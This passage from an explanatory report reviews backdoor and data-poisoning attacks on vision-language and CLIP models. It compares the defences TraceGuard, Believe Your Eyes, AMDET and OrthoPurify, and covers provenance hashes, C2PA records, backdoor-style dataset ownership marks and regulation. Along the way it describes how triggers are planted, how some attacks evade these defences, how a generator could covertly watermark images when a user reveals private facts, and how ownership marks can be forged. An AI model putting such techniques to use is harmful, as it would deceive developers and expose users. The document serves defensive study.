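Here c is the average count among the suspicious examples minus the average among the rest. Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4.0 and the rest average 0.3. The score is 0.05 × (3.7 − 2) = 0.085. If the top 10% average 3.0 and the rest 0.2, the score is 0.10 × (2.8 − 2) = 0.08, so TraceGuard would choose 5%. It can then adjust the selection, for example by finding an uncommon phrase that many suspicious examples share and selecting every example that contains it.

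The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each method removed, using the detector by Huang and colleagues as one of the comparisons.

| Attack | Image–caption similarity | Huang and colleagues | TraceGuard | Clean data lost with TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CLIP | 97.4% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Natural word, image search | 9.1% | 4.0% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Shadowcast | 0.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 7.4% |
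| TrojVLM | 6.6% | 4.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 12.8% | 90.0% | 5.8% |
| Average of all 19 attacks | 36.5% | 7.4% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The 4.8% for the patch attack is hard to reconcile with the 99.9% AUC that Huang and colleagues report for a very similar attack. Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M instead of 2.3 million, and a CLIP model trained on so little data may produce less useful vectors. The cut-off may also explain part of the difference, because the older detector removed nothing in three of the 19 tests. The cause hasn't been established, so outlier detection may not work as well on small datasets.

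In models trained on data that TraceGuard had filtered, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. However, for an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs and the success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing every poisoned pair cut the rate to 1.6%.

TraceGuard was also unreliable when Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison. They tried an attack called BadCLIP++ at four rates between zero and 5%, and each time TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but found none of the poison. In the main comparison, it had found all the poison from the same attack at a rate that works out at about 0.3%, so its success must depend on something besides the rate. An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works may also be able to avoid it. When the natural-word attack used two versions of the target text, TraceGuard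 found 13% of the poison instead of 100%.

The method also removes data when there is no attack. It discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in unpoisoned datasets from a single source, and 20% of those in one drawn equally from four sources. In the mixed dataset, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M but 6% to 7% of those from COCO, a research collection of photos with human-written captions.

These results suggest how TraceGuard might handle a planted watermark, though this is again an inference. TraceGuard doesn't search for visual marks, so a common watermark wouldn't hide a target phrase that kept appearing with unrelated pictures. A clean-label attack with varied, truthful captions would be harder to detect. TraceGuard might also flag ordinary stock photos, since an agency's name can recur in the captions of very different pictures. Removing those photos could stop a model from learning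 a shortcut but would also discard useful data.

### Cleaning data for a fine-tuning service

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can study how a model processes each customer's images. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Believe Your Eyes. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. When an image contains a patch trigger, a backdoored model's attention is often concentrated on the patch, with little on the rest of the image.

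The company first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data, then runs the training images through it again. For each image, the method records the attention that the model gives to each part of the picture as it begins its answer. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 parts. If a(t) is the share of attention on part t, the entropy is

H = −Σ a(t) · log a(t), summed over all 576 parts

Entropy is high when attention is spread out. If every part gets an equal share, H is log 576, or 6.4. If one part gets 90% and the others split the rest equally, H is about 1.0.

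The method calculates this entropy for every layer of the language model and keeps the layers where the images fall into two clearly separate groups. It averages the entropy over those layers, removes the images in the low-entropy group, and fine-tunes the original model again on the rest. The company doesn't need data it already knows is clean, but it has to fine-tune twice.

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples by placing a small black square in the centre of each image and giving them all the same target answer.

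| Model and task | Poison removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, science questions | 94.7% | 97.3% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5, photo captions | 80.3% | 82.8% | 1.4% |
| InternVL2.5, science questions | 97.9% | 97.1% | 9.0% |
| InternVL2.5, photo captions | 82.0% | 76.6% | 12.4% |

The number of poisoned examples remaining didn't predict the attack's success. On the science questions, about 33 remained for LLaVA and the attack almost never succeeded, while about 13 remained for InternVL and the attack succeeded 9% of the time. Normal performance fell only slightly, with LLaVA's accuracy on the science questions dropping from 91.7% to 89.6%.

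Rong and colleagues also tried to spread the model's attention by putting several patches on each image. The method still found 89% of the poisoned examples, but about a fifth of the examples it removed were clean. A translucent watermark across the whole image could be harder for it to catch, because the faint picture in *BackdoorVLM* did not concentrate attention on one spot. A corner logo is more like the black square, so the method seems better suited to logos than to marks that cover most of a photo.

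Some defences change the training process instead of the data. Li and colleagues tested one called Robust Instruction Tuning against a backdoor attack on vision-language models. It reduced the attack's success rate by 97 percentage points but reduced normal performance by 92 points. Filtering with TraceGuard reduced the success rate by 96 points and normal performance by only one point.

### Checking a model without its training data

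A developer who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a method that looks for backdoors in the model itself. It checks the text encoders of CLIP-style models for triggers in the user's text, so it doesn't detect image overlays.

A text encoder produces a vector for each token in a sentence. In a backdoored encoder, these vectors become unusually similar when the trigger is present, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET searches for an artificial vector that has this effect when inserted into ordinary sentences. The vector must also change the meaning of the whole sentence and make the encoder behave differently from an earlier version the developer trusts.

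This search can also succeed on a clean model. Wang and colleagues found a natural backdoor in OpenAI's original CLIP. To distinguish it from planted backdoors, they made small changes to the vector they had found and measured how much worse it performed. In backdoored models, the results formed a smooth bowl around the vector, whereas in clean models they were irregular.

In tests on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones, AMDET found 89% of the backdoored models, and 92% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. Each check took between five and six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

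These figures would be worse in practice, because far fewer than half of downloaded models are likely to have a backdoor. In one test on CLIP, AMDET found 92% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean ones (calculated from the reported precision). At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, AMDET would flag about nine of them along with about 130 clean models. On SigLIP, another CLIP-style model, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

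### Removing a backdoor from the weights

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, do this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. If W₀ is a matrix of weights before fine-tuning and W is the same matrix afterwards, the update is

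ΔW = W − W₀

Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in this update. Yang and colleagues compared the five main directions in backdoored models with those in models trained on clean data for the same task. Most of the backdoored directions were within 30° of their clean counterparts, but one was more than 70° from any direction in the clean update. Removing that direction disabled the backdoor.

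A developer doesn't normally have a clean version of the fine-tuned model for comparison. The researchers therefore make a rough substitute by training the original model on 64 clean examples for only eight steps. That is too little to teach it the task well, but enough to show which directions clean training would take. Their method, OrthoPurify, then treats any main direction more than 50° away from these as part of the backdoor and subtracts it:

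W(repaired) = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

D contains the suspicious directions, each of length 1. For example, if one row of the update is (3, 4) and the suspicious direction is (0, 1), the row becomes (3, 0). The rest of what the model learned from fine-tuning stays in place.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with six attacks and two tasks. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 cases. The table shows image captioning results for two of the six triggers, the patch and a pattern blended over the whole image. The blended pattern is the trigger most similar to a translucent watermark. Pruning here means deleting rarely active parts of the network and then training on clean data.

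| Model and trigger | No repair | More clean training | Pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, patch | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, blended pattern | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, patch | 99.8% | 59.0% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, blended pattern | 95.7% | 19.3% | 55.1% | 0% |

The LLaVA results add to the evidence from *ImgTrojan* that further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. OrthoPurify usually roughly maintained or improved the model's normal performance, but in one test, LLaVA's score for answering questions about images fell from 70.2 to 61.4.

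In the main tests, only the projector was fine-tuned. The method also worked in two tests in which the attacker had fine-tuned all seven billion parameters. When an attack had altered only the image encoder, the method reduced the attack's success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%.

Knowing the defence did not help an attacker much. Yang and colleagues tested this by penalising the backdoored update for departing from the directions of clean training, which made the suspicious direction harder to recognise. Lowering the defence's threshold from 50° to 20° still removed the backdoor. With a stronger penalty, the backdoor stopped working even without a repair.

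OrthoPurify requires the model's original weights, W₀, and can remove only what fine-tuning added to them. If the model learned to respond to a watermark during its original training on web images, that association is already in W₀ and will survive the repair. An association learned from ordinary watermarked pictures during fine-tuning could also survive if the 64 clean examples contain similar pictures and teach the same shortcut.

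## Records of where images came from

A developer who can't reliably recognise a poisoned image can check its origin instead. This could help against any trigger, because the check doesn't depend on what the picture shows. But the record of origin has to survive from publication to training, and the developer needs some reason to trust the source.

### What a file hash proves

Carlini and colleagues recommend hashes from SHA-256, a function that turns a file into one of 2²⁵⁶ short codes. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same code.

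Suppose a curator downloads the file x and publishes its hash, H(x). Years later, a developer requests the same address, receives the file x', and keeps it only if

H(x') = H(x)

A match shows that the developer has the file the curator saw, not that the file was harmless. The check also relies on an honest curator and an unaltered list.

The hash also stops matching if a host merely recompresses or resizes a picture, such as the Northlight agency's lighthouse photo. A perceptual hash avoids this by giving similar-looking pictures similar codes. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its code matches the original's. An image with a small logo added in the corner might pass the check without any adjustment.

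Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that verified the hashes.

### Publishing addresses or images

A curator can avoid the problem of changing files by distributing images instead of their addresses. This is expensive for large collections such as LAION-5B, whose images take up several hundred terabytes. It also makes the curator responsible for copying the images. Lee and colleagues point out that a curator who publishes only addresses passes this responsibility to the people who download the images, who may wrongly assume that the curator has already dealt with consent.

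Hosting copies of the images protects best against altered files, but it makes it harder for owners to withdraw their work. If Northlight deletes its photo, later users of a list of addresses can't download it, but a copy in a hosted dataset stays there until the curator removes it.

Lee and colleagues ask curators to publish the address of the web page where each image appeared, as well as the address of the image itself. Suppose a travel blog displays a photo stored on Amazon's servers. The blog's terms of use may restrict copying, but the image's address leads only to Amazon. Largely for this reason, Lee and colleagues could not determine the licence type for 47% of the images from CommonPool's 50 largest domains.

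Developers could also use page addresses for security, to trace a suspicious caption. After finding one planted pair, a developer could search for others from the same website, even if the images were on different servers.

### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. It calls these records Content Credentials. They work as follows:

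1. A camera or editing program records facts about the picture, such as when someone took it, how they edited it and whether they used AI.
2. The program adds a hash of the picture's content.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature and compare the hash with the picture.

If a designer combines several pictures, the new record can include the history of each one. An editing program that doesn't support the standard may leave the old record unchanged, but the hash will no longer match the edited image.

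A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. The signer is often a program or device, and the core standard does not identify its user. C2PA also does not assess whether the recorded information is true.

A valid record doesn't make an image safe to train on. An attacker could add a logo to a photo in ordinary editing software and receive a valid record that accurately lists the edit. An honest agency could sign thousands of photos with its watermark on them, and a model could still learn the watermark as a shortcut. The signature doesn't cover the alt text on somebody else's web page, so a genuine, signed photo of a lighthouse could end up in a dataset with the caption "a bowl of soup".

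These records mainly help developers favour reputable sources and trace problems more easily. The creator can also use the record to state whether they allow AI training. A developer would have to check the record before resizing the image, because resizing changes the content so that it no longer matches the hash.

### How often the records survive

The C2PA group has hundreds of members, including Sony, Nikon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But its system is voluntary and depends on websites keeping and reading the records.

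Indicator, a publication about online deception, has tested whether social media platforms use such records to label AI-generated content. Its reporters published 516 posts in 2025 and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content (*Tech platforms fail to label AI content C2PA metadata*). In March 2026, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that labeling was still inconsistent across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in a test of more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

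Some of the gaps come from competing formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that OpenAI and Google's Gemini use C2PA records, while Meta AI uses a different metadata field. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

These audits counted labels, so they don't show how many files kept their records. A platform can read a record, put a label on the page and then delete the record from the file. Most major platforms do this when they recompress uploads, according to *Content Credentials C2PA how platforms label AI assisted content*, a guide by the marketing company Make Influence. If that is right, a crawler that collects pictures from social media will usually get them without their records.

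An invisible watermark can survive the loss of a file's metadata, so C2PA allows a watermark to point to a record stored elsewhere. Software can then use the watermark to find the file's history.

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, use a typical design. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, z, and then expand it to full size. A small neural network, E, turns a 48-bit message m into a slight change to that version:

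z' = z + E(m)

The detector reads the message by compressing the finished picture again and estimating each bit. If the bits from an unmarked picture were random, about 24 of the 48 would match the message. The probability of at least 36 matching would be about 1 in 2,800, so a detector can recognise the mark even after editing has damaged part of the message.

Braun and colleagues use this design to demonstrate an attack in which an image generator secretly marks its pictures if the user mentioned something private, such as a pregnancy, earlier in the chat.

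Google's SynthID is widely used but has limited value for finding poisoned images. It can show that an image came from Google's AI, but this is little help in identifying what someone later added, and ordinary photos have no such signal. Detection tools also vary in availability and reliability. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

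### Watermarks as statements by owners

Northlight puts its name on its photos to show who owns them, and a developer who treats the name only as noise can miss that information. Lee and colleagues studied how the owners of images in CommonPool express their wishes and how closely the dataset follows them.

Researchers first looked for copyright information in a version of CommonPool 1% the size of the full collection. They could download 47.7 million of its images with English captions.

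| Where they found copyright information | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
| Text visible in the image | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| Copyright field in the file's metadata | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| Any of these | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

Multiplying by 100 gives about 122 million images in the full collection, not counting those with captions in other languages. The three methods found almost entirely different images, so checking only one place would miss many notices. About nine-tenths of the images had the information in their metadata, which is not visible in the picture or included in the pixels a model trains on.

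A copyright notice doesn't necessarily mean the owner objects to AI training. In the United States, copyright protects original work automatically, with or without a notice, but a notice makes it harder for someone who copies the work to claim they didn't know it was copyrighted.

Lee and colleagues also read the terms of service for the 50 domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites that forbid scraping, though most of those terms don't mention AI. The 50 domains supplied about 45% of the English-caption images, so the bans cover roughly 27% of all English-caption images. The figure is uncertain because some of the terms belong to storage companies, not to the websites that published the pictures.

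Many site owners apparently want people to find their pictures but don't want AI companies to collect them. Among images from sites whose robots.txt file mentions OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that exclude it completely. None came from sites that completely exclude Google's image-search crawler.

This conflicts with the cleaning methods described earlier. Software that erases Northlight's name may prevent a model from learning a shortcut, but it also removes the agency's ownership claim while keeping its photo. Anyone who later receives the cleaned copy will have less reason to ask who owns it. A developer who detected the watermark and erased it would also struggle to say they didn't know about the claim.

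Deleting the whole image avoids this conflict, but the developer loses a useful picture. Keeping the image with its mark preserves the claim but doesn't give the developer permission to use the image.

Some overlays are a poor guide to the owner's wishes. A website may stamp its logo on a picture it doesn't own, and a photographer may watermark a photo but still allow AI training. Lee and colleagues therefore call for one shared system in which owners opt in to AI training, but the industry has not agreed on one.

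### Ownership marks that are backdoors

Some of the hidden marks that dataset owners plant to prove misuse are deliberate backdoors. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, describe one such scheme. For a dataset of labelled pictures, their method has four steps:

1. The owner chooses a class, such as "horse", and selects a small share of its pictures.
2. The owner makes changes too slight for people to notice, which stop a trained classifier from recognising the horses.
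3. The owner adds a secret trigger, either a coloured patch or a faint texture, and keeps the correct label.
4. The owner publishes the dataset with the altered pictures in it.

The second step is necessary because a model that can already recognise the horse is unlikely to learn the trigger. Tang and colleagues found that adding the trigger to a few correctly labelled pictures was essentially ineffective. When many pictures in a class had it, the model relied on it too much and did worse on ordinary pictures, much like the models that relied on watermarks to recognise cartons. An attacker who puts a watermark on truthful images may face the same difficulty, although clean-label attacks on CLIP have worked without the second step.

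To check a suspect model, the owner shows it 200 pictures from other classes, with and without the trigger. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "horse" with the trigger and q the probability without it. The owner claims a match if a statistical test supports

p − q ≥ 0.1

If the average probability of "horse" rose from 0.02 to 0.45, for example, the difference of 0.43 would be far above the threshold.

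When Tang and colleagues marked 10% of one class, the test identified every model trained on the marked data in all three image collections. It never flagged a clean model. In a collection with 200 classes, this took only about 50 marked images. The trigger produced the chosen answer between 45% and 88% of the time, which was enough for the statistical test.

The method was less reliable when the suspect model had a different design from the one used to prepare the pictures. In one collection, the detection rate fell from 100% to 66% for one alternative design and to 58% for another.

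Anyone who discovers the trigger can exploit the backdoor, whatever the owner intended. A developer who removes poison may also destroy the owner's evidence. Someone who plants a malicious backdoor could claim to be protecting a dataset, because no one can tell the motive from the marked files alone.

Proof of ownership can also be forged. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer whom a dataset owner has accused of misuse. The developer searches the public dataset for marked pictures, then trains a small neural network to design a different-looking mark. The new mark must produce the same answer as the original in the disputed model and have no special effect on a clean model. The developer can then present it as a rival proof of ownership.

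Li and colleagues tested this on six marking schemes, each with 10% of the data marked. In almost every test, the forged mark passed the ownership check as convincingly as the original. In one case, the forged mark produced the chosen answer 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the original. They did not test the scheme by Tang and colleagues, which relies on the same kind of evidence.

One of the six schemes uses a computed, watermark-shaped pattern. Models trained on the marked data gave the chosen answer for every test picture with the original pattern. This shows that a watermark-shaped trigger can work, but the pattern was optimised for the purpose and appeared in the training data far more often than an attacker could expect to achieve.

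A forged mark shows that the owner's mark is not unique, so the test can't establish whose mark came first. The forgery doesn't show that the accused developer is innocent. Li and colleagues suggest that owners register a hash of their mark with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the data, but note that owners rarely do this because of the cost and complexity.

### What governments advise and require

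In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published non-binding joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages organisations to review the guidance.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

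| Measure | US and allied guidance | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and check file hashes | Advised | Not required |
| Use signed provenance records | Advised | Not required |
| Get suppliers to certify that data has no known poison | Advised | Not required |
| Name the main websites scraped | Not specified | Required |
| Describe how the company respects owners' opt-outs | Not covered | Required |

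The US and allied guidance also tells developers to record each resized or cropped image as a new entry, so that a legitimate edit doesn't look like tampering. It acknowledges that hashes can't protect data taken directly from a web crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. For such data, it recommends accepting an image–caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. This would make an attack more expensive but would also exclude most personal photos and small websites. The guidance says organisations that can't check crawled data properly should not use it for now.

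It also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. Later results from Souly and colleagues on text models give reason to doubt that this is enough.

The EU summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Companies must identify each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given type of content. For websites they scraped themselves, they must list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rules took effect for new models in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

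The template is mainly meant to help people exercise their legal rights, including copyright, and is too broad to reveal most poisoning. If a company used one million images from public datasets, a poisoned set of 20,000 (2%) could appear only in a general description. If the company scraped 200,000 domains, it would list 20,000 of them, probably not including an attacker's website with 300 images. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell copyright owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain.
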